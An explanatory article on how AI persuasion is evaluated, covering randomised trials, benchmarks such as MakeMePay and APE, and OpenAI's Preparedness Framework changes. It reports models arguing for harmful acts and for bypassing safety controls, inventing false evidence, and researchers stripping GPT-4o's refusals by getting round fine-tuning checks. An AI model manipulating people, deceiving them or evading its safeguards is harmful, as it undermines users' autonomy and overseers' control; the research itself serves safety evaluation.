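# Why AI persuasion is hard to evaluate: unnoticed influence, text-only tests and effects that build up

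## What a persuasion test tries to measure

An AI persuasion evaluation tests whether an AI system can change what people believe or do. AI companies run these evaluations on their own models. Academics and government bodies also run them, including the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government. The concerns behind this work include election campaigns, fraud and the possibility that an AI system might talk its own overseers into a bad decision. The evidence comes largely from experiments in which paid volunteers type messages to a chatbot, and much of the debate is about how far those results apply to ordinary life.

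### One test, step by step

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used the usual design in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They asked paid online participants to rate their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, then randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation. Some talked to an AI model instructed to persuade them by supplying information, some talked to a human persuader, and a comparison group chatted with a model about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, all participants rated the statement again.

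Random assignment lets researchers attribute the result to the conversation. People who choose to discuss immigration with a chatbot probably differ from people who don't in how interested they are in politics or how firmly they hold their views, and those differences might explain any later gap between the two groups. If researchers randomly choose who talks to the persuasive model, these traits will be spread about evenly across the groups, as long as the groups are large.

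The treatment effect is the difference in average outcome between the two groups. Suppose 1,000 people talk to the persuasive model and 1,000 to the neutral one, and both groups start at an average rating of 50. At the second rating, the first group averages 62 and the second 52. The treatment effect is 10 points rather than 12, because the comparison group moved 2 points without any persuasion, perhaps because people's answers drift a little when they answer a question twice.

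The first rating is not strictly necessary for this calculation, but it makes the estimate more precise and lets researchers look separately at people who disagreed at the start. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 77,000 British participants three questions on the 0 to 100 scale before and after the conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 among people who had initially disagreed. Part of that gap may exist because people who start lower have more room to rise, since someone who starts at 95 can gain only 5 points.

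A treatment effect also depends on what the comparison group did. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave the comparison group cards with one-sided arguments to read, so their results show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. An effect is easier to show when the comparison group has a neutral chat instead, so results from the two designs should not be compared directly.

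### Points, standard deviations and odds

Most studies report movement in percentage points along the attitude scale, which is easy to misread as the share of people who changed sides. If scores above 50 count as support, ten people who each move from 30 to 40 are all still opponents, while ten who each move from 45 to 55 have all switched, even though the average change is 10 points in both cases.

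Across their first two studies, Hackenburg and colleagues put the AI's effect at about 14 points over all participants. They also found that 48% of the people who began as opponents and then talked to the AI ended up as supporters. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the second covers only opponents and doesn't subtract those who might have become supporters anyway. In the same work, where the outcome was a donation out of a £1 bonus, one "percentage point" is one penny.

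Other studies express an effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. If the standard deviation on a question is 25 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations, written as d = 0.2. On a question where nearly everyone agrees and the standard deviation is only 10 points, the same shift is d = 0.5. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a British experiment on what happens when people learn that a chatbot has instructions to persuade them, assumed d = 0.20 in simulations for planning its sample. Such assumptions matter because small effects take many participants to detect.

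For yes-or-no outcomes, such as signing a petition, researchers often use an odds ratio. The odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. If 24 of 120 people in the comparison group sign, the odds are 24 to 96, or 0.25. If 40 of 120 sign after talking to the model, the odds are 40 to 80, or 0.5. The odds ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.25, or 2, although the share who signed rose only from 20% to 33%. A rise from 1 person in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 would give almost the same ratio, so an odds ratio is hard to interpret without the baseline. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios even for beliefs, by counting whether a participant crossed the midpoint of 50 towards the model's side or, if they started at the midpoint or on that side, moved further in that direction.

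All these units are based on answers to survey questions. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, revive a distinction from the psychologist Carl Hovland, who defined an opinion as the answer a person usually gives to a specific question and an attitude as an inclination to approach or avoid something. They think changes of attitude are more dangerous, because attitudes are closer to what people do. By Hovland's definitions, the "attitude scale" in most experiments measures opinions. Hovland also warned that a person may seem persuaded for the moment and then carry on exactly as before.

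### Fair means and foul

A treatment effect shows that people's views or behaviour changed, but not how the change happened. Researchers need a vocabulary to describe that process, and a common one comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind.

Persuasion here means influence that shapes a person's beliefs or actions and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, which works through incentives nobody can resist, such as a threat of bodily harm. Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken the person's own decision-making. Deception is manipulation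 that plants a false belief, but manipulation can also work without false statements, as when someone plays on a friend's guilt.

The two routes are hard to separate in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. A chatbot can likewise mix fair and unfair methods in one conversation, and if the participant's rating then rises by 10 points, an evaluator can't tell from the rating which methods caused the increase.

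Definitions also differ on whether persuasion must be intentional. Persuasion usually means communication intended to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, but Burtell and Woodside drop the requirement of intent for AI systems. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though Google did not intend to convince him of it. An experiment that gives the model a goal tests only deliberate persuasion, so it reveals little about beliefs that a model spreads by accident.

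El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the new belief or action. On this account, rational persuasion involves no process harm, but it can still lead to outcome harm. For example, good arguments might convince a parent to cook a nutritious meal that their child turns out to be allergic to. Outcome harm also depends heavily on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user but hurt another who is already underweight.

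Akbulut and colleagues turned the distinction into two measurements:

- Propensity is how often a model tries manipulative tactics under given instructions. They counted the share of the model's replies that contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or a false sense of urgency. This stands in for process harm.
- Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change as a result, compared with a baseline. This stands in for outcome harm, though only loosely, since a changed mind is not always a harmed one and good arguments may have changed it.

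Propensity is more convenient than efficacy because a developer can measure it before the public uses the model. However, the Google DeepMind trial suggests that propensity does not reliably predict efficacy. Instructions that made the model far more manipulative often did not lead it to change more people's minds.

### No answer key

A mathematics benchmark comes with the right answers, and a coding benchmark comes with programs that check whether the submitted code works, so both can be scored from the model's output alone. Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute, defines influence as getting people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. Influence is harder to measure because a transcript alone doesn't show how people would have responded otherwise. The same excellent argument may leave one reader's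 view unchanged and change another's considerably, depending on who they are, what they already thought, the setting and the length of contact.

Gausen ranks the available methods roughly by complexity and cost. The cheapest is a refusal benchmark, which checks whether a model turns down requests to influence people. Next come automated conversations in which a second program plays the user, then red teaming, in which experts try to provoke bad behaviour, then the study of chat logs from real use. Randomised trials with people are the most expensive. The two cheapest methods are also the most common because evaluators can repeat them regularly, but they observe only the model. Gausen, whose own team runs very large randomised trials, calls such trials the gold standard for measuring how influence affects people, because researchers can change one feature of a model and measure the effect.

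Even a good trial mostly yields an average, which can hide large differences between people. If 10 of 1,000 participants move by 60 points and the other 990 do not move at all, the average treatment effect is 0.6 points. Most readers would take that for no effect, even though ten people changed their minds dramatically.

Tests are also limited by ethics. Akbulut and colleagues say researchers cannot defend causing real harm to participants, so the people in their study made choices about investment funds and food supplements that did not exist. The researchers treat small, apparent harm as an indicator of larger risk. That seems reasonable, but the step from a fictional fund to somebody's savings is still an inference. This also matters for the law because, as the same researchers point out, the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause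 "significant harm". An experiment cannot ethically cause such harm.

### Doubts in both directions

Many critics think that these experiments understate what AI systems can do, partly because participants have agreed to take part in a study. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the consent form mentioned a possible conversation with an AI model. Knowing this may put people on their guard. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that persuasion weakens when people learn of the chatbot's persuasive purpose. People under covert influence get no such warning, because they don't recognise its aim or even that it exists. El-Sayed and colleagues add that long conversations allow persuasion in steps too small to notice. The people who are easiest to influence may also be missing from the samples, or the average may hide their results, as it did for the ten above.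 Akbulut and colleagues leave the exploitation of vulnerable groups to future work.

Another reason is that nearly all of these studies use text, while AI systems can now also speak and appear on video or in a robot's body. El-Sayed and colleagues confined their own analysis mainly to text, but their list of features that might aid persuasion includes intonation, gaze, facial expression and touch, which typed messages lack. Results for text still matter in their own right. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns send billions of text messages in each election cycle and that hundreds of millions of people type to chatbots every week.

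A 15-minute experiment cannot show what months of daily contact would do. Burtell and Woodside worried in 2023 that long one-to-one relationships with a chatbot would create familiarity and allow subtler persuasion, and Gausen describes influence as accumulating over repeated exposure. But when Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months after a single conversation, most of its effect had gone. A one-off test cannot show whether further conversations add to the remaining effect or only restore what was lost.

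The experiments may instead overstate the danger, because they pay people to take part. Suppose a conversation moves those who complete it by 10 points, but only one person in fifty would complete it without payment. The average effect across everyone the campaign approached would be 0.2 points. Both teams led by Hackenburg raise this problem about their own results, and the 2025 paper describes attention as a critical bottleneck. Participants in the 2025 studies could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven. This is only slight evidence that people would stay without payment, because the participants had already sat down to take a paid survey.

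## Tests that use no human subjects

The cheapest persuasion tests use no human subjects. In some, one AI model tries to persuade another that is playing a person. In others, graders rate a model's arguments, but nobody checks whether the arguments changed the graders' own minds. A run can take only minutes, and it can cover topics that researchers could not ethically try on volunteers, such as terrorist recruitment. However, it is hard to know how much these tests reveal about people.

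### OpenAI's early tests

OpenAI used three of the best-known tests and for a time published the scores in its system cards, the safety documents it releases with new models.

In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist who tries to get money out of another model in conversation, and the score depends on whether the other model pays. In MakeMeSay, the persuading model instead has to get its partner to say a codeword without the partner working out what the word is. If the codeword is "shore", the persuader might talk about seaside holidays. This takes some skill at steering a conversation covertly, but the partner loses nothing by saying the word, so it has little reason to resist.

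The ChangeMyView test is named after a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Models write replies to such posts, and human graders compare them with Reddit users' replies. A model scores at the 80th percentile if graders find its replies more persuasive than about 80% of the human ones.

A percentile cannot be converted into a treatment effect. A reply could beat 90% of Reddit replies and still move the average reader by only one point, if most of those replies move readers by less. The scale also has a ceiling, because once a model beats almost every human reply, a much more persuasive successor can hardly score higher. Another weakness, which Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) point out in *It's the Thought that Counts*, is that one person supplies the opinion and another judges the reply, so the model cannot tailor its argument to the person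 judging it.

The scores from all three tests are now mostly of historical interest. They date from before April 2025, when OpenAI stopped formally tracking persuasion as a risk. The seven main points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model do not include persuasion. They cover subjects such as cyberattacks, attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and whether the model stays within its authorised tasks.

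### Counting attempts

The Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, measures only whether a model tries to persuade. Kowal and colleagues chose this measure because they wanted to test extremely harmful topics, where they could not use volunteers, and they did not trust a simulated person's change of mind. They argue that a failed attempt still matters because the same message might work on somebody more vulnerable.

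The test runs as follows:

1. A simulated user, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives a statement and a starting belief in it of between 0 and 20 out of 100. It writes an opening message that disagrees with the statement.
2. The model under test receives an instruction to persuade the user that the statement is right, and replies.
3. The two continue for three rounds.
4. A judge model, again GPT-4o, reads each of the tested model's messages in context and decides whether it is an attempt to persuade. A smaller model identifies refusals.

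Each message counts as an attempt to persuade, a refusal, or neither. The test uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six groups: harmless facts, harmless opinions (such as that cake is better than pie), controversial views, conspiracy theories, appeals to bypass safety controls, and extremely harmful acts such as mass murder and human trafficking.

Every model tried to persuade the user of the harmless statements. Most also argued for conspiracy theories and for bypassing safety controls, although OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes refused. Models differed most on the extremely harmful acts. The table gives approximate attempt rates for those acts, including results the team added in February 2026.

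| Model | Attempts on extremely harmful topics | Published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% | 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 2025 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 30% | 2025 |
| o3, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet | almost none | 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 | almost none | 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | almost none | 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | 90% | 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | 25% | 2026 |

GPT-4o tried to persuade somebody else to do what was described in 59 of the 100 extremely harmful statements, even though it refused all 100 when Kowal and colleagues rewrote them as direct requests for help. A benchmark of ordinary harmful requests would have missed these persuasion attempts.

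Developers can make models less willing to argue for extreme positions. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, reported that after they disclosed their results to Google, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to do so than earlier versions. FAR.AI, in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, also reported large drops in willingness for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

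But the improvement did not last at Google. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), Kowal, Timm and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, and that compliance rates had risen and fallen across successive Gemini releases. A good result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 with GPT-6 Astra as its leading model.

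Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are harder to fix after release. For a five-week course project, Begmuratov ran part of APE on four of them and found that they argued for 85 to 100% of the conspiracy theories.

To check the judge model, three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, and the judge agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.66. On the extremely harmful topics, agreement fell to 77% and kappa to 0.55. The sample deliberately included hard cases and left out plain refusals, so the judge probably does better in an ordinary run. Kowal and colleagues also had five different models judge the same GPT-4o conversations on extremely harmful topics, and the attempt rate ranged from 56% to 65%. That spread is small enough to separate GPT-4o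 from a model that almost always refuses, but too large to rank two models a few points apart.

The judge could not measure how strong an attempt was. When the researchers asked models to persuade at a given intensity on a 100-step scale, the judge did little better than chance at guessing the intended level, and it chose some numbers, such as 85, far too often. APE therefore counts a clumsy argument and a brilliant one equally. How readily a model tries to persuade also doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds in trials with people, so a high APE score is best read as a failure of safeguards rather than an estimate of how many people the model would convince.

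APE also tests whether a model will persuade when instructed to, more than whether it would do so on its own initiative. The standard prompt includes an instruction to persuade "as if your life depends on it". Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a model that complies with an open request to undermine human control differs from one that slowly builds a user's trust for its own ends.

Other benchmarks cover some of what APE leaves out. DarkBench, by Kran and colleagues (2025), tests for "dark patterns", a term from web design for tricks that put a company's interests ahead of its users'. A chatbot might favour its developer's products or encourage a user to treat it as a friend. PersuSafety, by Liu and colleagues (2025), uses simulated conversations to examine which unethical strategies a model adopts. Its topics are closer to everyday life than APE's and include relationships, marketing,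 money and health. Like APE, both benchmarks measure propensity, because they assess what the model does.

### Simulated people and real ones

APE uses a simulated user only to keep the conversation going, whereas MakeMePay bases its score on what the simulated user does. That score is informative about fraud against people only if the simulated user gives way to roughly the same appeals as a person would.

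A simulated user may be easier or harder to persuade than a person. Developers train chatbots to be agreeable, and a model playing a role has no savings to lose, so it may agree to pay far too easily. It also has no friends who share its opinion and would be annoyed if it changed its mind. But a model instructed to play a sceptic may stay sceptical even when the arguments are good enough to make a person begin to doubt.

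The score also depends on which model plays the target. Suppose the same persuader gets money from one simulated target in 60% of conversations and from another in 20%. Without data from people, nobody can tell which figure is closer to the rate with real people. Even APE's results depend slightly on which model plays the user. GPT-4o as persuader refused 28% of the extremely harmful requests when GPT-4o also played the user, and 19% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

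These tests could be useful even if their absolute numbers are wrong. If models that do better against simulated people also do better against real ones, a developer could use the tests to spot a sudden jump in ability. The available evidence gives little support even for this weaker assumption. Kowal and colleagues report that researchers have had limited success in getting AI models to match human judgements of which texts are persuasive, including in simplified settings. They also describe the idea that language models adequately simulate human thinking as widely disputed. This evidence is indirect, because judging a text is not the same as being moved by it, but a model that can't tell which argument people find stronger is a poor substitute for them.

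A direct check would test the same persuading models on volunteers and simulated users, then compare how much each group changed its views. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues already provide the human data for British politics. A convincing simulation would reproduce their average effect and the larger effect among people who initially disagreed. It would also rank the models in the same order by persuasiveness and roughly match the shares of people whose views barely changed or changed a great deal.

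Even if a simulation passed, researchers would have reason to trust it only for arguments about policy. They most want a substitute for human subjects on topics such as recruitment to a terrorist group, where they can't collect human data to compare with the simulation's results.

Long conversations are another problem. When Kowal and colleagues let the models talk for ten rounds, the models tried to persuade less often as the conversation drifted off topic or the persuader began to flatter its partner, so the researchers settled on three rounds. A person who talks to a chatbot every evening may also drift off topic, but still has a relationship with it and remembers earlier conversations, which a short simulation does not reproduce.

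### When refusals hide ability

A capable model can also score low because it refuses to take part. Suppose model A refuses to play the con artist in 60% of MakeMePay conversations and gets paid in half of the rest, for a score of 20%. Model B never refuses and gets paid in 30%. B scores higher, but A succeeds more often when it tries, so A would be the better con artist if someone removed its refusals. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card for deep research, a research tool it released in 2025, that safety measures may reduce a model's capacity for manipulation in MakeMePay.

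Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. It can involve better prompts, extra training or the removal of refusals, which can be fairly easy to remove. Kowal and colleagues did this with OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples, by getting round the checks meant to block harmful training data. GPT-4o had refused between 9% and 39% of requests involving extremely harmful acts, depending on the type of act. After the extra training, it refused 2% at most. The experiment didn't test whether the altered model was any better at changing minds.

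Much smaller changes also affect the results. Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate on extremely harmful topics fell to 75% when the researchers deleted two sentences from the prompt, one describing the exercise as a research study and the other containing the line about its life. Its attempt rate differed far more between the low and high reasoning settings, which control how much the model reasons before replying. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every setting, so more reasoning does not reliably strengthen a model's safeguards or get around them.

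An evaluator needs to test two versions of a model. Testing the released version shows what an ordinary user can get from it, so refusals count as part of the result. Testing a version with the refusals removed gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could do. If a company tests only the released version and reports a low persuasion score, readers can't tell whether the model lacks the ability to persuade or refused the requests.

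OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for handling the most severe risks from its models, already has rules of this kind. Evaluators are to use the strongest available settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because attackers may later find better methods. But these rules apply to the risks that OpenAI formally tracks, and the 2025 framework removed persuasion from that list.

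### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In April 2025 the company replaced these with biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

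- Plausible: there is an identifiable route from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: evaluations can closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with tools from before advanced AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is felt at once, or nothing feasible could prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

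OpenAI stated that persuasion does not fit these criteria, but did not specify which ones it fails. It likely fails the last one, since a gradual shift in public opinion is neither immediate nor clearly irreversible. It may also fail the one on measurement, since a MakeMePay score is weak evidence about people. The company also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what would replace the category: rules for how its models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence campaigns. One advantage is that investigators who watch real accounts may catch a campaign that no pre-release test would have predicted. But they can start only once the model is in use, and a low-profile conversation between one person and a chatbot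 is much harder to spot than a network of fake accounts.

Critics objected that OpenAI had gone further than its own criteria required. The framework also has Research Categories, such as nuclear and radiological risks, for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that persuasion was not made one of these categories. He had considered its inclusion one of the strengths of the original framework. His objection seems fair, because if persuasion is hard to measure, that is a reason to fund research into measuring it, which is what the Research Categories are for.

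Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory matter. In the same article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

The framework still covers some persuasion used as a means to other ends. For example, the Research Category for long-range autonomy covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without human direction, including any "social engineering" (tricking people into giving access or information) it needs. The category would not cover a model that changed millions of political opinions.

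OpenAI announced another revision of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after AI agents it was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence had suggested that GPT-6 Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the revision as a rewrite. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) commits the company to "evolve" the framework, and most of the announcement's detail concerns monitoring, alignment and the security of research systems. It does not mention persuasion, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework since.

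By then, manipulation had reappeared in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which sets out how the company meets Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The document lists harmful manipulation among the key risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. But OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the new document does not restore persuasion to the tracked list. Harmful manipulation is also a narrower category than persuasion, and may not cover a model that leads people into harm with honest arguments.

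## Experiments in which people argue with a chatbot in text

The best evidence on how well AI persuades comes from trials in which a chatbot argues with volunteers, because simulated users can't show whether people would change their minds. These trials leave little doubt that a short conversation can shift people's answers. It is less clear whether human persuaders would do as well as the chatbot, or how much of the effect would remain outside a paid survey.

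### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues designed their 2025 experiments to find out which features of a model affect how persuasive it is. They tested 19 models on 707 British political issues and varied the models' size, training, instructions and knowledge of the participant.

Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) more than a message from the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52%) more. These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points, so most of the effect doesn't depend on conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) found even less benefit from conversation. The AI in that study changed people's attitudes, but interaction did little better than a single generic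 message. The study was smaller, though, and could easily have missed a gain of 3 points.

Model size affected persuasion less than many people had feared. Hackenburg and colleagues gave a set of open-source models identical training for conversation, and each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added 1.83 points. Among models as their developers released them, size made no clear difference. The estimate was 0.32 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from -1.18 to 1.85. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025 and probably equal in size, differed by 3.50 points, probably because of post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

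For their own post-training, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change a participant's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked one. This added 2.32 points to the open-source models, but only 0.63 points to the models that developers had already trained heavily. Llama-3.1-8B, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An evaluator who tests only the big companies' models would miss small but persuasive models like this one.

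Personalisation made little difference. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and some also received details such as age and political party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than 1 point. But this information came from a short questionnaire, so the result may not hold for a chatbot that can draw on months of someone's private conversations.

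### Information and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight sets of instructions, most of them based on theories of persuasion. The most effective set told the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence, and produced an average effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the participant's moral values was less effective than this basic instruction, and so was "deep canvassing", in which the persuader begins by drawing out the other person's views.

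This fits a simple account in which chatbots persuade mainly through information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight sets of instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Density explained 44% of the explainable variation between all the experimental conditions, and 75% among the developers' own models. The evidence is still partly correlational because the researchers randomised the instructions, not information density itself, and an instruction to supply facts may also change a model's tone or the length of its replies.

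When the chatbots gave more information, it tended to be less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings matched those of professionals fairly closely, judged 81% of all claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was instructed to use facts and 78% under the other instructions. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor.

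The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told a model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, the researchers also found no sign that false claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. Models may make false claims simply because they run out of accurate ones when they have to produce many quickly.

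A determined actor who combined the best settings could achieve more than the average effect of 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, and the effect in those was 15.9 points. Among people who initially disagreed, it was 26.5 points. Nearly 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate.

### Elections

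Most people have a view on who should be president, even though many have no firm view on a given policy. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations shifted candidate preferences by more than traditional video advertisements usually do. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the conversations moved people in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less.

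Nature Asia (2025) reports that facts were persuasive here too, with evidence about policy swaying people more than arguments about a candidate's personality. It also reports that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even when they were instructed to stay truthful. A company could therefore unintentionally mislead voters more on behalf of one side if its model has learned more accurate information about the other.

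The comparison with advertising needs care because a campaign can show a short advertisement to millions of people who never asked to see it, whereas each of these conversations needed a willing participant. The preferences people give in a survey also may not match how they vote. Nature Asia adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would recur in a real campaign.

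### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders who had strong incentives. The four studies cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who chose the ten policy positions that everyone in the study argued for. The best persuaders in most groups could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows each group's effect compared with a neutral chat, and the AI's lead over that group.

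| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top 10% or so of a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, practising with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

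As part of their coaching, the 43 debaters who returned could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also see what the AI would have said at any point in those conversations. After the coaching, they made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but their average effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

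The AI's lead disappeared in one condition, which limited its speed and message length. Before coaching, the debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The researchers therefore made a version of the AI wait about 92 seconds and aim for about 51 words per message. This version tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval -1.7 to 1.6).

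The limits also cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, and these ratings fell about twice as far as their ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for almost 90% of the variation in persuasive effect. The experiment is much better evidence that information density matters than the 2025 correlations, because the researchers restricted how much the AI could write. It still doesn't show why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that suits a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

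The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up.

The tie matters because an AI that wins by writing five times as much as its opponent may lose that advantage in spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 300 words at once. The experiment suited the AI in other ways too. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, and canvassers usually make their case out loud. A friend or a family doctor might do much better than a champion debater, but the study didn't test this because all the persuaders were strangers to the participants.

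### A donation of up to £1

The last of the four studies measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK, or to an AI about a neutral topic. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, a charity AppcoUK had raised money for over seven years.

The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective as professionals comes from these figures. Most of the difference came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI.

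The result shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers, but the sums are tiny. Across the 1,528 people who talked to the AI, the extra donations come to about £325. Participants were also giving away a bonus they had only just received, which probably feels different from giving their own savings. AppcoUK's real campaigns raised an average of about £36 per donor, and the study can't show whether the AI would keep a threefold lead with donations of that size. The study is also poor evidence about fraud, because it tested a good cause and a model that argued from concrete facts about what donations achieve.

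### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 could durably reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. It remained unclear whether the model had an advantage because it was arguing for the truth, or could argue people into such beliefs equally well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested AI arguments both for and against conspiracy theories on 3,996 Americans.

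Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people with ratings between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for the theory or against it. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

| Model | Change when arguing for (points) | Change when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
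|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | -12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | -12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | -11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | -17.1 | 40.7% |
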